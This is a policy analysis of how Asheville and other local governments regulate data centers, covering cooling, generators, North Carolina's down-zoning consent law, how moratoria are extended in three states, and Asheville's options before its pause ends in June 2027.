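Several Randolph residents asked, with good reason, whether closed-loop systems are really closed. A system can circulate the same water past the servers in a sealed loop, then pass the heat to a second system that evaporates water in a cooling tower. A developer could truthfully describe the first part as a closed loop while the site used a large amount of water. Henry County's ordinance avoids this by requiring closed-loop technology and prohibiting evaporative cooling and cooling towers. If Asheville wants its cooling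 rules to save water, Henry County's wording is a safer model than a closed-loop requirement alone.

Strict rules on water can make a city's noise limit harder to meet, because cooling without evaporation may need more fans. Another Randolph speaker, Micah Day, worried about the anti-corrosion chemicals in cooling systems and the condition of the local river. A sealed cooling loop rarely needs draining, but the rules could require the owner to send any drained water to a treatment plant.

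Using recycled water, usually treated wastewater, reduces demand on the drinking supply. A data center can use it only if a treatment plant is close enough to justify building a pipe, and any of the water that evaporates no longer returns to the river. Asheville runs its own drinking water system, but a separate regional district treats the sewage, so the city could not arrange a recycled supply by itself.

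### Power supply and backup generators

Randolph County does not allow a data center to open fully until it connects to the electric grid. The owner may run generators only during outages or for routine tests, for up to four hours a month. These rules prevent a developer from running a data center on its own gas or diesel generators while it waits for a power line. Nashville also limits how often data centers may use fossil fuel generators on site, according to WPLN's *Nashville passes first regulations on data centers*.

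A site could connect to the grid through a line that carries only part of the power it will eventually need. A better requirement than a connection would be a letter from the utility, filed with the application, confirming how much power it can deliver and when. The city could then tie each phase of construction to the power available.

The four-hour monthly limit on generator testing is unclear because it could apply to each generator or to the whole site. A 100 MW campus might have 40 generators. If each may run for four hours and the owner tests them one at a time, neighbors could hear a generator for 160 hours a month. If the limit covers the whole site, each generator gets six minutes, which is too short for a serious test. An ordinance should set a limit for each generator and confine tests to weekday hours. Four hours a month is 48 hours a year, about half of the 100 hours that federal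 air rules generally allow an emergency generator for testing and maintenance.

Asheville has much less power over the electricity system. Duke Energy supplies the city, and the North Carolina Utilities Commission regulates Duke's rates and service. The city cannot tell Duke to refuse a data center, charge it more or protect households from the cost of new power plants. It can ask a developer for evidence about supply, such as a letter from Duke, but that would not settle who pays for the equipment.

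The legislature could do more through Senate Bill 730, which would protect against data centers raising residential electricity rates and require closed-loop cooling statewide. The state House had passed the bill by August 2026, when Randolph County adopted its rules, but the Senate had not. Randolph's commissioners planned another hearing on data centers once the bill was resolved. Asheville may also have to revise its draft if the bill passes.

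State building codes also limit what cities can require. Minnesota's code controls building components and systems, so Minneapolis cannot write its own rules for them. The city instead proposed that data centers report their planned energy and water use. North Carolina also has a statewide building code, so an Asheville rule on the efficiency of cooling equipment could be open to challenge. The "enforceable" energy standard that Asheville promises will most likely be a set of conditions on capacity, generators and reporting.

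The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), an advocacy group, argues that zoning is often a community's best opportunity to influence data centers, and sometimes the only one. That is largely true for noise and location. Residents whose main concern is their electric bill would do better to write to the Utilities Commission or their legislators.

### Counties that wrote rules without a moratorium

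Macon County, southwest of Asheville, amended its ordinance on August 11 without pausing applications. The commissioners voted unanimously after more than a dozen residents spoke, most of them against data centers. Planning Board Chair David Culpepper had advised them to fix weaknesses in the ordinance quickly and said they could still rewrite it or adopt a moratorium later.

The county's existing rules allow "high-impact" uses to operate from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. The amendment allows data centers, cryptocurrency mines and other server-based facilities to operate only from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. It also requires the 750-foot setback and prohibits operators from using shipping containers, railroad cars or truck trailers, as Perrotti reported.

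The limit on operating hours is the most severe of these rules. Customers expect a data center to run day and night, so one that had to shut down for 15 hours a day would have almost no commercial use. County Attorney Eric Ridenour was open about the purpose, saying the county would be in a stronger legal position "if you regulate it to the point that it's not going to happen." He doubted that any of the region's moratoria would survive in court, because promising to study a problem does not fix it.

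Ridenour has a point about speed. Macon's rules took effect without months of study, and a developer that applies later must follow them. But a rule that no data center can obey looks like a ban, and Ridenour's own remark would help a challenger argue that it is one. A nighttime noise limit would be easier to defend, because the county could explain what harm it prevents, and a data center that is quiet enough could comply.

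Randolph County's attorney, Ben Morgan, gave similar advice more cautiously. At least a dozen speakers wanted a moratorium, and many asked why the county did not ban data centers. Morgan replied that a court would probably overturn a ban and that the county was trying to be as restrictive as the law allows. The county's rules are demanding, but a developer could meet them. They also require the owner to set aside enough money to remove the facility if it closes, including a 10% contingency, and require a new cost estimate every five years.

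Randolph had an advantage over Asheville because it had added data centers to its zoning code in April 2024, so the commissioners had existing provisions to amend. Neighboring Davidson County also adopted stricter rules and rejected a moratorium in October, after hours of debate and a heated comment period (Laissle, 2026, *Davidson County adopts stricter data center rules, rejects moratorium*). On the coast, Leland adopted data center regulations in March 2026, before anyone had announced a project there (WilmingtonBiz, 2026).

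These cases weaken the argument that a local government needs a pause before it can write rules. If no developer has applied, a county that adopts adequate rules in one or two meetings gets the same protection from vesting as it would from a pause, and its rules do not expire. A pause is more useful when officials do not yet know what adequate rules would be. Asheville had more reason to pause because it had no existing definition and wanted to study low-frequency noise and very small data centers.

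### The down-zoning law

Unlike Hood River, local governments in North Carolina cannot down-zone land "without the written consent of all property owners" affected (Reason, 2024). The rule comes from a short provision in Senate Bill 382, a disaster recovery bill that became law in December 2024 when the legislature overrode the governor's veto. The magazine said this might be the strongest protection of its kind in the country.

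The law covers zoning changes that reduce the density or the number of uses allowed on a property. Outside residential districts, it also covers any change that creates a nonconformity, which is an existing use, lot or building that does not fit the new rules. The UNC School of Government lists these categories in its summary of a bill that would narrow them.

The law still appears to apply. *Twilight Zone?* (DeGraaf, 2026) reports that two bills to repeal or soften it were waiting in a House committee in the spring of 2026. The budget act that the governor signed on July 7 made large changes to zoning law, but NCBarBlog's account of them includes no change to the consent requirement. In September, Forsyth County staff still treated the requirement as a limit on what the county could do.

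It can apply to data centers. DeGraaf gives the example of a district that already allows them, where a city cannot bar new data centers and exempt the existing ones unless every affected owner agrees. Forsyth County's commissioners were able to refuse a data center near Rural Hall in July because the developer needed them to rezone the land. But Montgomery (2026) reported in *After rejecting one data center, Forsyth County confronts a harder question* that the county's code already allows data centers by right in many nonresidential districts. The county may need the owners' consent to tighten the rules in those districts. A district can include hundreds of properties, and one owner's refusal is enough to stop the change.

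Even a new setback might count as down-zoning if it reduced how much an owner could build, according to *NC's down-zoning ban*, an opinion article in Carolina Journal. The developer Eco TIP (2026) sued Chatham County and asked the court to declare that the county's pause on data centers violated the law's down-zoning provisions. If that argument succeeded, it could threaten Asheville's pause as well as its permanent rules.

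Asheville's best defense is that its code never listed data centers. If no district allowed them, choosing districts for them now would not take away a permitted use and might add one. A landowner could answer that the city would have treated a data center as a warehouse or an office, so the zoning already allowed it. The outcome may depend on how the city has classified similar buildings.

The July act lets owners raise this question early. A person with standing to challenge a development rule can now request a written interpretation of how the rule applies to particular facts, and the answer binds the city unless a board or court changes it. An Asheville landowner could ask whether the existing code allows a data center on an industrial lot. If staff said yes, the owner would have strong evidence that a later restriction was down-zoning. City lawyers should therefore decide how they read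 the existing code before anyone asks.

The city can also reduce the risk in how it writes the rules. If strict requirements start at 10 MW and no existing data center in the city is that large, the requirements would not make any current building nonconforming. The city could put noise limits in its general noise ordinance. That ordinance is separate from zoning, so the consent requirement should not apply to the limits. A ban on data centers across all industrial land would be much riskier.

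Mistakes have also become more expensive. Under the July act, challengers have three years instead of one to contest the text of a zoning ordinance, and that period starts only when they first have standing. Rules that Asheville adopts in August 2027 could therefore still lead to a lawsuit in the summer of 2030. Trade associations can sue on behalf of members who own land or want to build. If a court finds a city liable in such a case, the city must pay the challenger's reasonable legal fees.

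## Renewing a pause or letting it end

Writing data center rules often takes longer than the pause lasts. A council can then renew the pause, adopt whichever rules are ready, or let developers apply under the old code. Charlotte and Hood River renewed their pauses in the fall of 2026, while Minneapolis's expired before the city had any new rules in force. Asheville's pause ends on June 23, 2027, and the city's schedule could run past that date.

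### Hood River's renewal

Walker reported the renewal on November 17, about six weeks before the resolution was due to expire. The council probably voted on November 9, the second Monday of the month. Its two April votes on the subject fell on the second and fourth Mondays. The November date is unconfirmed, as are the vote count, the new end date, the councilors' reasons and whether any residents spoke. These details should be in the council's minutes.

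The most likely reason is that the city had not finished its development code, since Councilor Doug Stepina had wanted the pause to last until the code was complete.

Walker described the resolution as establishing the council's support for something, as well as its concerns about large data centers. What the council supports is unconfirmed, but the newspaper filed the article under Oregon's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), which Governor Tina Kotek had told to pause certain data center permits through July 2027. The council may have endorsed that pause or asked for permanent state rules, and the article's label is not enough to tell which.

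Supporting the permit pause would put Hood River on the opposite side from Umatilla, which had declared an emergency over the pause, but in line with opinion in the state. In a poll that OPB commissioned, almost two in three likely voters supported banning data centers temporarily. Both major candidates for governor also supported a moratorium.

The state's pause could not fully replace a local one in Hood River. The city has room only for small data centers, and a small one with a few backup generators might not need any of the permits that DEQ has paused.

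### The rules on extensions in three states

North Carolina, Oregon and Washington all require a council to hold a public hearing before it extends a moratorium. They differ on how long an extension can last and what the council must show. The Oregon row covers moratoria based on a compelling need, the usual basis for a pause to write zoning rules.

| State | Longest first pause | Longest extension | What the council must show |
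|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | No fixed limit, but no longer than the city needs | No fixed limit, but no longer than the city needs | It took the reasonable and feasible steps it had promised, and new facts justify more time |
| Oregon | 120 days | Six months each time | The problem still exists, and the city is making reasonable progress on it |
| Washington | Six months, or a year with a work plan | Six months each time | Findings of fact that support the renewal |

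In North Carolina a council has to meet both conditions to renew a pause. Its original ordinance listed what the city would do during the pause, so a challenger can compare that list with what the city did. The council must also explain in the new ordinance what has changed. A city that had only fallen behind on its planned work would have trouble meeting either condition.

Hillsborough, a small town near Durham, North Carolina, began a 60-day pause on May 28, 2026, only 17 days after staff first briefed the town board on data centers. The board then considered a longer pause, according to the Town of Hillsborough's *Data Center land use development moratoria extension*. The extension ordinance runs to May 27, 2027. Starting with a short pause quickly stops applications while a town prepares a longer one, but it creates a legal difficulty. Hillsborough gave the same main reason in both ordinances,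 that planning staff need time to study data centers. Unless the town also identified new facts, a challenger could argue that it knew from the start that 60 days would be too short.

Oregon's progress requirement suits a shortage of sewer capacity better than a gap in the zoning code. Sandy, a city southeast of Portland, stopped development on June 2, 2025, because its wastewater system was short of capacity. Soper (2025), a lawyer advising the city, asked the council in *Extension of Existing Moratorium on Development*, a report for a hearing that November, to decide on an extension while the repair work continued. Moratoriums based on a shortage of public facilities, like Sandy's, have their own timetable, but extending them requires findings similar to those for other moratoriums. An engineer can measure whether a sewage plant still lacks capacity. When the problem is a missing section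 of the zoning code, the council could solve it by voting, so each extension makes its claim of reasonable progress harder to believe.

Washington's requirement is easier to meet, because a county does not have to prove progress. Skamania County adopted its moratorium on August 18, 2026, and Columbia Gorge News reported a tentative hearing date of October 13, within the 60 days the law allows. If the moratorium is an ordinary six-month one, the county must hold another hearing and renew it by about February 18, 2027, to keep it in force. Seattle's council can also extend its pause by six months.

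### The Oregon test and Hood River

If Hood River's resolution was only a statement of policy, the council could renew it whenever and for as long as it liked. The statute applies only if the resolution was a moratorium in the legal sense, and the city has not made clear whether it was.

If it was, and the council relied on a compelling need, the first pause could have lasted only until August 25, so by November there would have been no moratorium left to extend. The council would have had to adopt a new one, with 45 days' notice to the state and a full set of findings. The city would have had to send that notice by September 25 for a hearing on November 9.

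On a more generous reading, the first pause's end date of December 31 stands, perhaps because nobody appealed in time. The council could then extend the pause to June 30, 2027, at the latest. It would have to give the state 14 days' notice of the hearing, so the deadline for a November 9 hearing would be October 26. An extension for another calendar year would be twice as long as the law allows.

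The council could easily show that the problem still existed if the code still had no provisions for data centers. Showing reasonable progress would be harder. The city had audited its old code and collected residents' views, but in April it had expected to finish the update by the fall. To make a convincing finding, the council would need to explain the delay and cite something specific, such as a completed draft or a date for the hearing on it. It would also have to set an end date, so it could not extend the pause until whenever the code was ready.

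In practice, the risk to the city is small, because hardly any owner would have a reason to challenge the extension. The city would still gain from using June 30 as its deadline, because by then the 2027 legislature should have taken up data centers and staff would know whether the new code needs to change again.

### Charlotte's extension

At the October 12 hearing in Charlotte, residents wanted a longer pause and workers wanted it to end. Zachary Turner reported in *Charlotte extends its data center moratorium for 11 months* (2026) that the proposal was for up to 11 more months, and that the council approved it unanimously two weeks later, moving the end date from November 5, 2026, to October 18, 2027. The council had also voted unanimously in June for the original 150 days, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte leaders pass 150-day moratorium on data centers* (2026). With the extension, the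 pause will last 497 days, more than three times its original length.

The construction workers had a reasonable concern, but the large projects that Charlotte exempted from the pause can go ahead. The workers therefore stand to lose mainly later jobs on projects that the city has not yet approved.

Kimberly Owens, who represents District 6, said the council had no other option. By late October that was nearly true, because the city had no draft rules to adopt and, without a pause, developers could have applied under the old code. A few months earlier, the council could have asked staff for a short definition and a temporary approval process in case the main work ran late.

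Charlotte council members said they were waiting on several things, mainly state action, before making permanent decisions, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026). A change in state law could count as a new fact that justifies an extension. The budget act that the governor signed in July changed several zoning rules a month after Charlotte's pause began, so the city can fairly say that conditions changed. Senate Bill 730, the pending data center bill, is a weaker justification because the Senate may never pass it. The legislature's two-year session ends before new members take office in January 2027, and supporters would then have to introduce a new bill. A city that waits for the state could therefore still be waiting when its extension ends.

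Charlotte would probably have more trouble showing that it took the steps it had promised. It consulted residents thoroughly, but it had also planned to publish a draft policy and hold a hearing on it before November 5, and it did neither. The statute excuses steps that were not reasonable or feasible, and the city could argue that 150 days was too short for all of them. That is believable, but the city would in effect be admitting that its original schedule was unrealistic. A court could also look closely at the moratorium's total length, because the US Supreme Court has suggested that it is skeptical of moratoria lasting more than a year.

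### Hillsboro after November 24

Soon after adopting a 120-day moratorium in July, Hillsboro, Oregon, told residents that its council could extend it by six months. In the second phase of its work, in the winter and spring of 2027, the city planned to write design standards, revise its tax incentives and fees for data centers, and respond to new state requirements.

The council was due to vote on Tuesday, November 17, on extending the moratorium by up to six months, according to Focal News' *Hillsboro Weighs Extending Data Center Moratorium as City Drafts Environmental Rules* (2026). The result is unconfirmed. On December 2, a week after the original end date, the City of Hillsboro's project page still described an extension as something the council could do. Either the council had not approved one or the page was out of date. The second seems more likely, because OPB reported in late October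 that city officials had embraced the push to slow and regulate data centers.

If the council did extend the moratorium by the full six months, it now ends on May 24, 2027. Hillsboro should be able to show reasonable progress, since it reassigned staff and brought its first code amendments to hearings within weeks. But spring lasts until late June, so the second phase could finish after the extension ends. Oregon law limits the length of each extension but not the number, so the council could hold another hearing in May and extend the pause again.

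If the council did not extend the pause, developers have been able to apply since late November under whatever first-phase rules the city had adopted, without the later standards for buffers, building height and green construction.

### Tying the end of a pause to new rules

A pause with a fixed end date can expire before new rules are in place. Some councils have tried to avoid this by tying the end of the pause to when they adopt the rules, but reporters have disagreed about what that means in Reno, Nevada.

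Reno's council adopted a 30-day pause in May 2026 and voted 6–1 on June 1 to extend it by about 15 months. The pause will last until August 31, 2027, "or until the city adopts new data center regulations," according to *Reno City Council extends data center moratorium, promises effort is not political* (Solis, 2026). Young reported in *Reno extends moratorium on new data centers through August 2027* that the city cannot lift the extension until it has added new regulations to its code.

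These accounts agree that the pause can end before August 31, 2027 only if the city adopts rules. They may differ on what happens if that date passes with no rules. On Solis's account, the pause would probably end anyway. Young's wording could mean that it would continue, or only that the council cannot end it early. The text of the council's motion would settle this, and a developer planning to apply in September 2027 would need to check it.

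Councilmember Meghan Ebert had pushed to connect the deadline to the rules because residents of her ward did not trust the council to follow through. They had some reason for doubt, since in February 2025 the city's planning commission recommended a moratorium, but the council voted down even minimum standards for data centers. It approved the Oppidan data center the next month. Councilmember Devon Reese, who asked for the 2026 extension, was running for mayor and had opposed a citywide moratorium. Reese denied that the extension was a delaying tactic, arguing that good rules take time and that the later date would let the city see what the Nevada legislature did in 2027.

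The council also voted unanimously to start writing the rules. 2 News reported that the rules will affect only new data centers, not the six already in the city. Naomi Duerr, another councilmember, asked staff to bring the council regular updates for public discussion. Those updates may do more to keep the work on schedule than the wording of the end date, because residents will be able to see a delay months before the pause ends.

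The pause in Hillsborough, North Carolina, ends on May 27, 2027, or when the town adopts its new rules, "whichever comes first." This wording is clearer than either account of Reno's. Developers can apply as soon as the rules exist, and the town cannot extend the pause indefinitely by failing to write them. North Carolina and Oregon law both require a council to set an end date for a pause.

A council can also tie the pause to a much larger project. In May 2026 the commissioners in Marion County, Kansas, extended their pause to June 1, 2027, after the planning commission advised waiting until the county had updated its comprehensive plan. The commission's chairman, Josh Weiser, said the county was still deciding whether to base its restrictions on power use, cooling, size, location or appearance, according to *County extends data center moratorium* (2026). Hood River took the same risk when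 it tied its pause to a full rewrite of its code, because delays in the housing sections delay the data center section, even if staff could write that section in a few weeks.

Marshalltown, Iowa, made a much smaller request. On November 23, 2026, its council unanimously extended a moratorium by 60 days, to January 22, 2027. At the same meeting, it passed its data center zoning ordinance on the second reading, as reported in Times Republican's *Council passes second reading of data center zoning ordinance* (2026). Iowa councils usually vote on an ordinance three times, so the extension left more than enough time for the final vote. An extension like this is easy to defend because the city's remaining work is clear.

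### The veto in Minneapolis

Rules can also fail after a council passes them. On November 12, 2026, the Minneapolis City Council narrowly passed an ordinance requiring council approval for every new data center. The ordinance was the second choice of people who wanted a complete ban, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations* (2026). The mayor vetoed it. On November 20, the council sustained the veto and sent a new ordinance to the planning commission.

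The commission scheduled a hearing for December 14, and the City of Minneapolis expected the council to consider the new ordinance on December 17. The city's six-month moratorium on most new data centers had expired, so Minneapolis would have neither a pause nor new rules for at least 27 days between the veto vote and the planned council vote.

The gap is less risky in Minnesota than it would be under the vesting rules in North Carolina or Oregon. Minnesota courts generally protect a developer from new zoning only once construction is well under way, so a company that applied in late November would probably still have to follow rules adopted in December.

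Asheville's mayor votes with the council and has no veto, but a majority of the council could still reject a draft, as DeKalb County's commissioners did in June. If the first vote takes place in the last week of a pause, a city has no time to try again.

### Asheville's deadline

The planning commission is due to see Asheville's draft on February 3, 2027, and the pause ends 140 days later, on June 23. The City of Asheville says the council will consider the draft in "summer 2027" on a date still to be set. If the council keeps to its usual second and fourth Tuesdays, its last regular meeting before the pause ends will be on June 22. A vote that day would fall within summer, which starts on June 21, and one day before the pause ends. A vote at any later meeting would leave a gap between the end of the pause and the council's decision.

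The city has not explained why it needs until summer, and state law allows an earlier vote. A council may act on a zoning change once the planning commission has had it for 30 days, even if the commission has not reported. If the commission received the draft on February 3, the council could vote as early as March 5. A hearing on April 27 or May 11 would give residents about three months with the draft and leave six weeks or more for changes or a second vote.

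The council has four main options:

| Option | What the council must do before June 23 | Rules for a complete application filed on June 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the full rules on time | Hold a hearing and vote | The new rules |
| Extend the pause | Hold a hearing, show that the city took its promised steps, and identify new facts | None yet, because the city does not process it |
| Adopt interim rules | Hold a hearing and vote on a definition and an approval process | The interim rules, or the later ones if the developer prefers |
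| Let the pause end | Nothing | The existing code, or the later rules if the developer prefers |

Suppose the council lets the pause end and adopts the rules on July 27. A developer that filed a complete application 33 days earlier, on June 24, could choose the existing code, which has no data center standards. Staff would first have to decide whether that code allows the project, perhaps by treating it as a warehouse. If staff refused it, the developer could appeal, and the city would have to defend its reading of the old code.

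A developer could take advantage of a gap of even a few weeks. The end date is public, and a developer can spend the whole pause choosing land and paying for drawings, so its application could be ready on the first day. This is unlikely, since no developer has proposed a data center in Asheville. But it was just as unlikely when the council adopted the pause, and the council decided then that the risk justified a year's delay. A gap at the end would undo much of the pause's protection.

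An extension would close the gap, but Asheville would need a better reason than running late. By November 2026 the city was already planning for a summer vote. An opponent could argue that nothing new had happened and that the city had chosen a schedule longer than its pause. The city could point to the July budget act, which became law two weeks after the pause began and gave developers more ways to challenge zoning. Evidence from the consultation might also count, such as a low-frequency noise problem, raised by residents, that required measurements in several neighborhoods. Staff should record such findings as they arise, because the council will have to list them in the ordinance.

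Interim rules would protect the city with fewer legal disputes over delay. The council could adopt a definition and require case-by-case approval for large data centers, then add the noise, water and energy standards later. A developer that applied before those standards took effect could hold the city to the interim rules, so they should include at least a basic noise limit. North Carolina's down-zoning law could be an obstacle if the existing code already allows data centers somewhere, but the full rules would face the same problem.

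The city needs to decide well before June whether to extend the pause. Charlotte's staff raised an extension with their council 52 days before that city's pause was due to end, and the council voted with ten days left. On the same timetable, Asheville's staff would tell the council by May 2 whether the rules will be ready. For a hearing on June 22, the city must publish its first notice between May 28 and June 12. If the draft is finished by then and only the final vote remains, the council could follow Marshalltown and ask for 60 more days, until August 22. That would be much easier to justify than another year.
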